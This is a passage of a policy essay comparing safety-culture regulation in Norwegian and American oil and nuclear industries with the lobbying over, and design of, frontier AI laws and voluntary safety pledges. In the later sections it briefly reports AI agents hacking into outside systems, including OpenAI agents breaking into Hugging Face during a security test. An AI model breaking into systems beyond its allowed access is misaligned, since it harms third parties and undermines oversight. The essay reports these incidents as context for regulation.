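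The effect may have faded because firms found the cheapest improvements when they made their first plans and had fewer left to find later. Planning may also have become routine. Coglianese and Crum worry that this could happen in AI, and think that without audits companies may just "go through the motions". A frontier developer is unlikely to run out of hazards to find, since each new model can bring new ones. But if it reuses a plan without much thought, that plan will go out of date faster than a chemical plant's would.

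This evidence is better than the evidence on many kinds of rule. The committee behind the four categories explained in The Regulatory Review wrote that claims about the categories' advantages and disadvantages are "too often anecdotal".

### Norway's culture clause

Since 2002, Norwegian regulations have required petroleum companies to encourage a "sound health, safety and environment culture". The regulator published a booklet explaining that each company should decide what this meant. Critics asked how an inspector could audit a culture and how a company could know whether it was complying.

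*Regulating the Intangible. Searching for Safety Culture in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* examines what happened next through interviews with 8 people from the regulator and 13 from the industry. The researchers asked the industry group about culture programmes at three oil companies.

In the early years, companies misunderstood the clause. One official had expected it to become "food for the consultants", and thought it had. Companies bought staff surveys and programmes aimed at individual workers, some of which included T-shirts with the words "I am responsible for safety here". The regulator had wanted companies to think about how the whole organisation, including its managers, created danger. The regulator was partly to blame, because the original clause referred to getting "everyone" to take responsibility. The regulator later removed that word.

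The T-shirts look like paper compliance, but the companies seem to have been more confused than resentful. Explaining the purpose of a rule could therefore help more with these companies than with the laboratory staff, who understood the fifteen-minute handwash rule and thought it was excessive.

Many of the regulator's engineers saw no use for the clause at first, and one of their colleagues worried that they would turn it into a checklist. The engineers didn't do that, and they gradually came to see its point. One person with an engineering background took a long time to be convinced but could now defend the clause "from here to eternity".

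Officials found the clause most useful for questioning top managers. They asked executives what information they received that showed how safety was really going, and the executives fell back on monthly accident statistics. BP relied on similar figures before the Texas City explosion. A clause that gets regulators to ask about this may be worth having even if they never enforce it.

The regulator chose not to issue orders under the clause. One investigation team considered issuing one but decided against it, and an official hoped the clause would never be the legal basis for a decision. Companies could discuss their weaknesses without fearing a penalty for having the wrong culture, although the regulator could still punish them for breaking other rules.

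Someone from the industry called the regulator "very brave" for introducing the clause and praised the discussions it started. However, some company interviewees said they would have run their culture programmes anyway. Interviewees were also recalling a decade or so of events, and people who have run a programme have reasons to remember it favourably. The researchers interviewed no front-line workers and did not measure accidents. The study suggests that managers can come to accept a law about culture, but it can't show that the law made workers on oil platforms more careful.

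### The case for sticking to rules

Other researchers were much less impressed. Gudela Grote and Johann Weichbrodt argued in 2013 that regulators should "stay away from safety culture and stick to rules instead". Others dismissed the clause as political rhetoric and "window dressing". Kringen, who studied the regulator using documents, interviews and observation from 2005 and 2006, concluded that the effort eventually faded, partly, he thought, because nobody had systematically worked out how the idea of culture fitted with the existing rules. He also warned that a vague idea could distract people from more concrete problems, and the interview study concedes that it may have drawn attention away from design and technical safety.

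Kringen collected his evidence while the confusion was still recent, yet he thought the experiment had encouraged people to reflect. The formal effort may have faded while the idea continued to influence the questions inspectors asked. That would be a modest achievement, and hard to distinguish from changes the industry would have made anyway as it learned more about safety.

Grote and Weichbrodt's advice makes good sense for enforcement. A company fined for its attitudes would not know how to avoid another fine, and its staff would have good reason to resent the penalty. The Norwegian regulator partly followed this advice in practice by issuing orders only under other rules.

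Vague requirements can still work, though. Norwegian petroleum regulations also require all activities to be "prudent", and international shipping rules require "good seamanship". Regulators and companies can work out what such words mean over time, but this takes patience and frequent contact.

### The American nuclear policy statement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also decided against making safety culture a binding requirement. In a 2011 policy statement, it said it expects everyone who works with nuclear materials under its authority to maintain a positive safety culture, in which leaders and staff "emphasize safety over competing goals". The statement lists nine traits of such a culture, including a questioning attitude and an environment where people feel free to raise concerns, but the commission can't fine a company for lacking them.

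The commission does have other ways to act on a poor culture. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid. The commission later began to consider safety culture in its regular oversight, and it can ask a plant with serious performance problems to have its culture assessed. It can also shut a plant down, as it did at Peach Bottom. The policy statement therefore comes from an agency that operators already take seriously. Operators also face the industry's own inspections through INPO.

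The International Atomic Energy Agency gives similar advice. According to *Regulating the Intangible*, the agency tells regulators to set a general requirement on management systems and keep up a dialogue with companies, rather than write detailed requirements for safety culture. The paper found few studies of whether regulators who follow such advice influence safety culture.

### American offshore rules before and after Deepwater Horizon

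The National Academies' *U.S. Offshore Safety Regulation Pertaining to Safety Culture* describes how offshore oil companies persuaded the U.S. government to rely on voluntary safety plans for nearly twenty years. In 1991 the regulator announced that it was considering a rule on safety management, and most respondents asked it to wait so that the industry could develop a voluntary approach. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published one in 1993.

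Enthusiasm for the voluntary programme began to wane in 2000. One sign of this was how many companies took part in a related survey of safety performance:

| Year | Companies taking part | Their share of offshore oil and gas production |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 70 | 85% |
| 2003 | 36 | 74% |
| 2009 | 17 | 47% |
| 2010 | 91 | 85% |
| 2012 | 86 | 99% |

The jump in 2010 came in the same year as the Deepwater Horizon disaster and the first compulsory rule, so it's hard to say how much either contributed. Answering a survey also doesn't show that a company runs a good safety programme. But participation declined under a light regime that the industry had asked for, which counts against the view that companies will take more care if regulators leave them alone. In 2006 the regulator proposed a pilot programme that would have given companies with outstanding safety records fewer inspections and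 more responsibility, but only one company was interested.

In 2009 the regulator proposed requiring firms to have a plan with just four elements, including an analysis of hazards. Two industry groups replied that it was "difficult to understand" how this would do much to keep wells under control. About seven months later, a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. The National Academies committee thought that most of the earlier accidents the groups had cited involved missing or failed management systems, and that better planning would have prevented those accidents.

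Nobody can know whether a compulsory plan would have prevented the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and the committee had the benefit of hindsight. Still, companies that knew their own work well saw no purpose in a rule that seems to have been aimed at a real weakness. Arnold worried about rules that make no sense, but a regulator can't rely on the industry alone to identify them.

The same industry groups opposed a stricter rule on reporting incidents. After the regulator published it in 2006, the number of reported injuries, fires and crane incidents rose sharply, which suggests that companies had not been reporting many of them. The rule was prescriptive because the regulator wanted figures it could compare. A regulator that lets companies write their own plans may still need to tell them exactly what to report, or it won't know whether the plans are working.

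One part of the American offshore industry already had something closer to strict management-based regulation. From 1995, companies that wanted to produce oil or gas in deep water had to submit a plan with a full risk assessment, which the regulator reviewed before approving the project. These facilities produced more than six billion barrels of oil with one death and no significant pollution. The regulator treated deepwater drilling more traditionally, and drilling had a worse record, with 31 deaths over about six decades. The committee thought a similar review of drilling would probably have prevented the disaster. This comparison is only suggestive, since drilling a well is a different job from producing oil from a finished one.

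In October 2010 the government made full safety plans compulsory. In 2013 it also required companies to let anyone stop work when they see an imminent danger, involve employees in the safety programme, and have an independent auditor lead the audits. The committee disliked the auditor rule because it thought a truly independent audit by the company's own staff could work better, since it "reinforces ownership of the safety culture". This concern is reasonable, but managers can put pressure on internal auditors, as happened to Boeing's design checkers. Outside certification did not clearly help the chemical industry, so neither kind of audit is a safe substitute for a capable regulator.

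The new regulator also issued a policy statement on safety culture in 2013. The regulator had promised that no regulation would follow, but an industry group feared one and argued that Norway's experience showed that "mandating a safety culture may not always achieve the desired results". The committee found this puzzling, since Norway's offshore industry had an outstanding safety record and widely supported its regulator's work on culture. That safety record makes it hard to argue that the culture clause did much harm, though it doesn't prove that the clause helped.

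According to the National Academies committee, most of the changes right after the disaster added detailed requirements and approvals, and regulators kept spending most of their resources on these. The safety plans added to the old system but did not replace it.

### What Norway had that AI regulation lacks

Norway's culture clause depended on a good deal of trust between companies and the regulator. Officials could ask embarrassing questions without companies assuming a penalty would follow. American offshore companies lacked that trust and saw even a non-binding statement as a first step towards regulation. Frontier AI developers in the United States are in a similar position, because federal investigators are demanding their safety records and California is suing one of them. Trust can also go too far. In 2019 Norway's auditor general criticised the petroleum regulator for being too reluctant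 to use its stronger powers.

Norwegian unions also have a recognised role in safety and sit in permanent forums with the companies and the regulator, so workers can object when managers produce slogans instead of real precautions. Unions have little presence at frontier AI developers. Researchers there have some bargaining power because their skills are scarce and they can resign, but a company may become less careful if its most worried staff leave. Whistleblower laws help individuals report serious problems but don't give staff a regular say in how their company writes its safety plan.

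Even the Norwegian regulator's highly qualified engineers took years to learn how to talk to companies about culture. California sends its AI incident reports to an emergency services office. An agency without enough expertise would have to judge safety plans mostly by their documents, which makes it easy for companies to comply only on paper.

AI regulators have the advantage of having only a few frontier developers to oversee. Coglianese and Lazer note that Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the American agency lacked the resources to do so. An AI regulator could review every plan before a company relied on it, and talk regularly to the people who wrote it. It could also hire experts fairly quickly if a government were willing to pay them well. Trust and a role for staff would probably take much longer to develop. If an AI law demanded a good safety culture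 before then, the main beneficiaries would probably be consultants, as they were in Norway for the first few years.

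## How AI companies have fought, shaped and requested regulation

In 2025 most of the leading American AI developers signed a European code that commits them to promoting a healthy risk culture, much like Norway's clause for oil companies. A year earlier, several of the same companies fought a Californian safety bill. This kind of backlash is easy to study because companies put their objections in writing. If Arnold is right, they should object most to rules that make no sense. They often did complain about arbitrary rules, but cost and competitive position explain their behaviour at least as well. Their lobbying is also weak evidence of how carefully their engineers work.

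### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047 in 2024 to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. In the version that legislators were considering that July, a developer had to:

- write a safety plan, with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe
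- be able to shut the model down completely
- review the plan every year and hire an outside auditor
- certify the model's risks to the state under penalty of perjury
- report safety incidents within 72 hours

The bill would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance. California's attorney general could have sued a developer over an inadequate plan before anyone was harmed. The penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

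The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a long list of objections. It called his wish to protect Californians "laudable" but argued that the thresholds were arbitrary, the wording was vague, and existing law already covered crimes such as building biological weapons. It also objected that executives would have to swear to the size of harms that nobody could estimate. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell executives to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless. This is a plausible account of how a rule leads to companies complying only on paper.

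The firm also had commercial objections. It argued that startups would have to pay outside lawyers, while large companies already had many lawyers on staff. It also said the bill would favour companies that keep their models closed over those that release them for anyone to download, and that developers might leave California. The firm funds startups and open models, so these points would matter to it whether or not the bill made AI safer.

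Some of the letter's evidence was weak. It noted that three existing models had already passed a limit of 3×10^25 operations, but it counted their whole training runs, while the limit applied to the computing a developer used to adapt a model that the bill already covered. The letter had a stronger argument that a fixed limit quickly goes out of date. It cited an estimate that the computing used to train models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a company whose largest model used 4×10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about eight months, although the $100 million condition would still have exempted cheap models.

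Anthropic (2024) raised a different objection in a July letter to the California Assembly. It agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent catastrophes and that the law should require safety plans. But it opposed "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement", in which the state decides what a good plan contains and punishes companies that fall short before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own framework, yet found many ambiguities when they first tried to apply it to a product. They thought a state agency with no experience building AI models would do worse.

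Anthropic proposed that companies publish a plan and choose its contents themselves. The state would punish companies that had no plan, didn't follow their plan or lied about it. If a catastrophe occurred, a weak plan would count against the company in court.

This is close to Arnold's argument that staff will respect a safety protocol only if it is right. However, some of Anthropic's other requests would simply have made things easier for the company, including narrower protection for whistleblowers and 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours.

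### What happened when legislators changed the bill

In mid-August 2024, legislators adopted many of the changes critics had asked for. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". They also limited the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. If companies disliked the bill mainly for its arbitrary parts, their opposition should have weakened after these changes.

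On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of California's SB 1047 now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. In the same letter, Amodei wrote that people coming to associate safety regulation with "burdensome or illogical rules" was one of the worst things that could happen to the field. He thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had paid too little attention to this risk until late in the process.

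Other opponents barely changed their positions. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter the same day, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the matter. A day later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked Newsom for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). It called the bill premature, said it would duplicate federal work and feared that small businesses would lose access to open models. The letter didn't mention the amendments. Explaining the bill better or tidying its wording couldn't have answered these objections, because they applied to almost any state law on the subject.

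Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that it regulated models by their size, so it could miss small but dangerous ones while imposing strict standards on harmless uses of large ones. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, also attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. It is impossible to tell from the governor's message how much the lobbying contributed.

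### Disclosure laws in three states

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their advice for a new bill, SB 53. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill because it relied on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates". Newsom signed it in September 2025. The table compares SB 53 with the earlier bill and with Anthropic's proposal of July 2024.

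| | SB 1047 in July 2024 | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | Enough testing for "reasonable assurance" | Up to the company | Must cover certain topics, but the company decides how |
| What the state can punish before any harm | An inadequate plan | Having no plan, not following it or lying about it | Much the same as in Anthropic's proposal |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
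| New agency | Yes | No | No |
| New liability for a catastrophe | Yes | Yes, if a weak plan contributed | No |

SB 53 is close to what Anthropic had asked for, except that it leaves out liability, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider shift in state frontier AI bills after SB 1047, toward transparency and away from liability. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is also smaller, at $1 million. Under the July version of SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have faced a $100 million penalty for its first violation.

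Amodei's August 2024 letter warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. Under SB 53, a company chooses its own promises and can be punished for breaking them, but not for making weak ones. A developer can face a penalty for running only nine of the ten tests it promised, but not for promising five and running all of them. Even staff who fully support the law might therefore advise their company to promise less.

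Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, when it takes extra precautions, how it secures its models and how it uses outside evaluators. It has to review the framework every year and give reasons for any important change. When it releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It can remove trade secrets and security details from either document, as long as it describes what it has left out and why.

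New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the three laws are very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires independent audits. This requirement applies to large developers from January 2028, and Dougherty (2026) reports that the audits will be annual.

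The audits could make it harder for companies to comply only on paper, although outside certification did little for the chemical industry.

Some people who usually distrust regulation support disclosure requirements. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too quickly for prescriptive rules. This is some evidence that the type of rule affects how much opposition it meets. But SB 53 is much cheaper to comply with than SB 1047 would have been, which could also explain its milder reception.

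### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to show how companies could meet those duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

Under the chapter on safety and security, developers should promote a "healthy risk culture". Suggested signs include leaders who set the right tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. This goes further than the state laws, which mostly cover documents, reports and whistleblowers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the code. OpenAI and Google had opposed SB 1047, but they were evidently willing to accept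 some outside expectations about safety, even vague ones about culture.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that its copyright provisions went too far. So xAI, at least, was not deterred by the safety rules. Copyright rules can restrict the data a company trains on, which makes them a burden whether or not their purpose is clear.

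European companies also objected to the wider Act. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone major parts of it for two years. Mistral still signed the code later that month, agreeing to follow part of an Act it had lobbied to delay.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The European Parliament and national governments agreed on a delay in May 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. This was a fair reason, since people are unlikely to see the point of a rule when nobody has told them how to follow it. The delay also saved companies money, but it left the main duties on general-purpose models in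 place.

### Campaign money and attempts to override state laws

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence who writes the rules. In August 2025, backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

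Leading the Future argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold the industry back and that the country needed a single national policy. Congress had already considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to curb state AI laws.

Members of Congress have since tried to combine federal rules with limits on the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a June 2026 draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would override state AI laws for three years, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to press reports, the White House was also considering a trade in which technology companies would support a package of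 online safety bills in return for some protection from state AI laws. *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills is a Bad* (2026), published in June by the free-market R Street Institute, urged the companies to refuse.

Concern about a patchwork of state AI laws is reasonable in general, because states regulate AI in hiring, insurance and many other areas. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework has to replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

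The complaint about differing state laws is weaker for frontier safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as using "the same core regulatory template". A developer that has published a framework for California has already done most of the work New York requires. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. A company that wants to override these laws without replacing them with similar duties probably objects to the duties themselves.

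### The disputes of 2026

By the middle of 2026, some companies were complaining that there were too few formal rules. The Trump administration had placed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation, now it wants the rules* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which executives at frontier developers called this ad hoc approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

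This is the best example from the AI industry of backlash against arbitrary government action. A company can't plan for an order that depends on what officials think that week, as it could for a strict rule it knew in advance. But the executives were talking about damage to business, and the report contains no evidence that any company's engineers became less careful.

In the same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for much stricter regulation, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would have to check powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted limits on this power to prevent political favouritism.

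He explained that he had supported transparency first because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a fixed list of requirements would probably have included many useless ones. In a footnote, he wrote that with such a list, a company could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that turn out to matter little, and that Anthropic had seen this happen with its own framework.

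The 95% figure looks like an illustration rather than a measurement, but it shows how easily a bad rule can backfire. If 95% of compelled work is worthless and the rest is worth as much as voluntary work, *q* in the earlier calculation is 0.05. Ten compelled hours then add only half an hour of useful effort, so the rule reduces useful safety work overall if staff respond by cutting their voluntary safety work by more than half an hour.

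Amodei's position has been fairly consistent. He wrote in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, and he asked for stricter rules 22 months later, after new models proved able to find serious weaknesses in computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said that his plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

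A large company could gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs smaller rivals proportionately more. If mandatory testing cost $10 million per model, testing one model would take 0.02% of a year's revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 2% for a company with $500 million. Exempting smaller companies, as the state laws partly do, would reduce the large company's advantage.

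The argument intensified in September, after a series of incidents in which AI systems hacked into outside computers. Amodei published an essay on 12 September with further proposals for regulation, and that weekend four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, endorsed a potential pause in AI development (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). White House adviser David Sacks had repeatedly dismissed such calls as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. He and the investor Bill Gurley pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, thought that Amodei was sincere but that his proposals would also benefit Anthropic's business in the long term.

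The White House chose self-policing instead. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it describes four layers of checks on the companies, including outside assessments and supervision by an independent board. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

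The accord resembles the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more than nuclear operators' inspections of one another, because it carries no legal penalties and no regulator could close a company for ignoring it. The companies are still subject to state laws and federal investigations, but those don't enforce the accord.

Many smaller companies welcomed the absence of rules. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself on* (2026) describes founders and investors celebrating the government's hands-off approach at a San Francisco technology event in October, within a month of the leading developers endorsing a possible pause.

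The federal position may soon change again. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. State laws are likely to matter for some time either way. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to override them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

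### Senseless rules or expensive ones

Some of the opposition looks like a reaction to badly designed rules. Anthropic softened its opposition to SB 1047 once legislators removed parts it thought arbitrary. Executives disliked unpredictable orders more than formal regulation, and European companies had good reason to complain about missing standards. Fighting these rules may even have improved them. SB 1047, for example, would have required uniform pricing for computing power, which has little to do with catastrophes.

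But hardly anyone opposed SB 1047 because they couldn't see its purpose. The companies understood the bill and thought it would cost too much or hurt them more than their rivals. Andreessen Horowitz praised the aim, and the US Chamber of Commerce accepted that government had a role in reducing AI's risks. The laboratory staff in Arnold's example, by contrast, thought their institution was only protecting itself.

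Positions also tended to match business interests. An investor in startups and open models opposed duties on developers, Meta objected to Europe's code when it was releasing open models, and leading AI companies became the most willing to accept a pause. But Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would probably have covered his own AI company, and Anthropic called for a slowdown just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public, when alarming investors could have cost it money.

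The two explanations overlap, so they are hard to separate completely. People who have to pay to comply with a rule look harder for its flaws, and a rule with many flaws costs more to follow. The amendments to SB 1047 are the best comparison, because they removed several arbitrary features while leaving a state safety law in place. One major critic changed its mind and at least two did not. These are too few cases for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a well-designed law would have fewer opponents and still meet serious resistance.

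### Company lobbying and the engineers' attitude to risk

In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom in a letter to sign SB 1047, warning that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The letter shows that a company's lobbyists don't speak for everyone who builds its models, though we can't infer what most engineers thought, because the signatories chose to take part and were a small share of the companies' staff.

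Conversely, a company can support regulation while ignoring its own staff's concerns. OpenAI and other companies endorsed a potential pause in September 2026. Later that month, as Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI publicly supported caution after seriously failing to practice it internally. Similarly, chemical companies that polluted more than their competitors were more likely to join Responsible Care.

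Lobbying could still affect safety culture indirectly. Engineers who hear their executives call every safety law absurd may start to see the precautions those laws require as absurd too. A safety team may also lose influence if its company has just spent millions defeating rules the team wanted. These effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured attitudes inside an AI company before and after a political campaign.

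The effect on the law itself is clearer. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California dropped the requirement for reasonable assurance, most of the possible penalties and the new liability for catastrophes. This lowers *m* in the earlier sum, so an AI company can be less safe than it would have been under a stricter law, even if its engineers are as careful as before.

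## Safety practice inside AI companies with and without binding rules

The European Union's duties on general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and California's SB 53 followed in January 2026. Before then, frontier developers worked mostly under voluntary commitments. Comparing a developer's safety culture before and after the change could help show whether binding rules weaken it, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The available evidence, which comes from documents, ratings and a few public events, suggests that some companies had begun weakening their commitments before SB 53 applied to them. As far as outsiders can tell, the law has so far changed what companies publish more than how they work.

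### The record of voluntary promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and guarding their weights. Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had kept its commitments. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did especially badly on guarding model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

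These scores partly measure how much companies disclose. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. Apple also had only about five months to act. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places, so the companies with the most dangerous models did better than the rest. But the White House never set up a way to check on any of the companies, and nobody knows how much the promises changed what they did.

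Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

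AI risk management is young, so low scores against nuclear standards are not surprising. The study also covers what companies wrote, and staff may be more or less careful than the documents suggest. Its findings on who makes decisions are more worrying for safety culture. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and few had given a senior executive responsibility for risk. Most used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, so an engineer who wanted to stop a launch could not rely on that wording.

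### Commitments that became weaker

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions of companies' frameworks. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the changes, the company's own account of the revision would not have told a reader what had changed and in which direction. This was more common for weakenings (70%) than for strengthenings (52%).

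Under a less strict test, which gives companies credit for mentioning the general kind of commitment that changed, they left out 30% of changes. The 75% figure is also somewhat too high, because Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it strengthened the commitment in another way. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently.

Dropping a commitment can be sensible, since removing one of the silly lines that Amodei described makes nobody less safe. Not being open about the change is harder to excuse. The people summarizing the changes may overlook some of them, but Zhu points out that accidental omissions would not make weakened commitments harder to find than strengthened ones.

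The most important changes concern pausing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade AI companies twice a year. According to its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. These pledges were an important part of the plan that Arnold wrote about in 2023, which fails unless a company can stop.

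Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the seven graders share its concerns. These views are a reason to treat the grades with some caution, but they matter less for the pledges, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

### Whether competition explains the retreat

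Competition seems to explain the weaker pledges better than resentment of regulation does. Some companies made their new pledges depend on what competitors do, and Stelling and colleagues found that under several frameworks, companies measure a model's risk relative to rival models. If every company promises only to add no risk beyond what its rivals have already created, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

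The timing also points towards competition. Stelling and colleagues reported weakened commitments in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it warned that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure work (quoted in Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*).

Legal caution is another possible explanation. Companies that expected SB 53 may have promised less to reduce their risk of breaking a promise. In that case, regulation would have weakened the promises without changing anyone's attitude to safety. Zhu's figures can't separate this effect from that of competition, and both may have contributed.

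Competition can't explain why companies differ so much. All nine companies in the institute's index compete with one another, yet their scores range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for the French developer Mistral, out of a possible 4.3. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Managers evidently have some choice about how to respond to competition.

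One observation by the institute's graders supports the idea that regulation replaces voluntary effort. They thought the ratings of the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek reflected China's regulations much more than any leadership by the companies. None of the three had published a safety framework, and the graders called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity". This is weak evidence, because the companies might have done even less without the regulations. Mistral and xAI, which face no such regulations, also received failing grades.

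### Failures, resignations and a shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about it. SB 53 and the European duties already applied, but they left OpenAI to decide how to run its tests.

Two employees who resigned that autumn criticized the AI companies they had worked for. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that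 it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Neither man complained, according to the reports, that regulation had made colleagues careless. Robinson's job gives his judgement some weight, but people who resign in protest are not typical of those who stay. In the month Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

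Resignations over a company's safety culture can also change that culture. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many employees who prioritize safety took his advice, the remaining staff would be less careful on average, even if no individual changed their mind.

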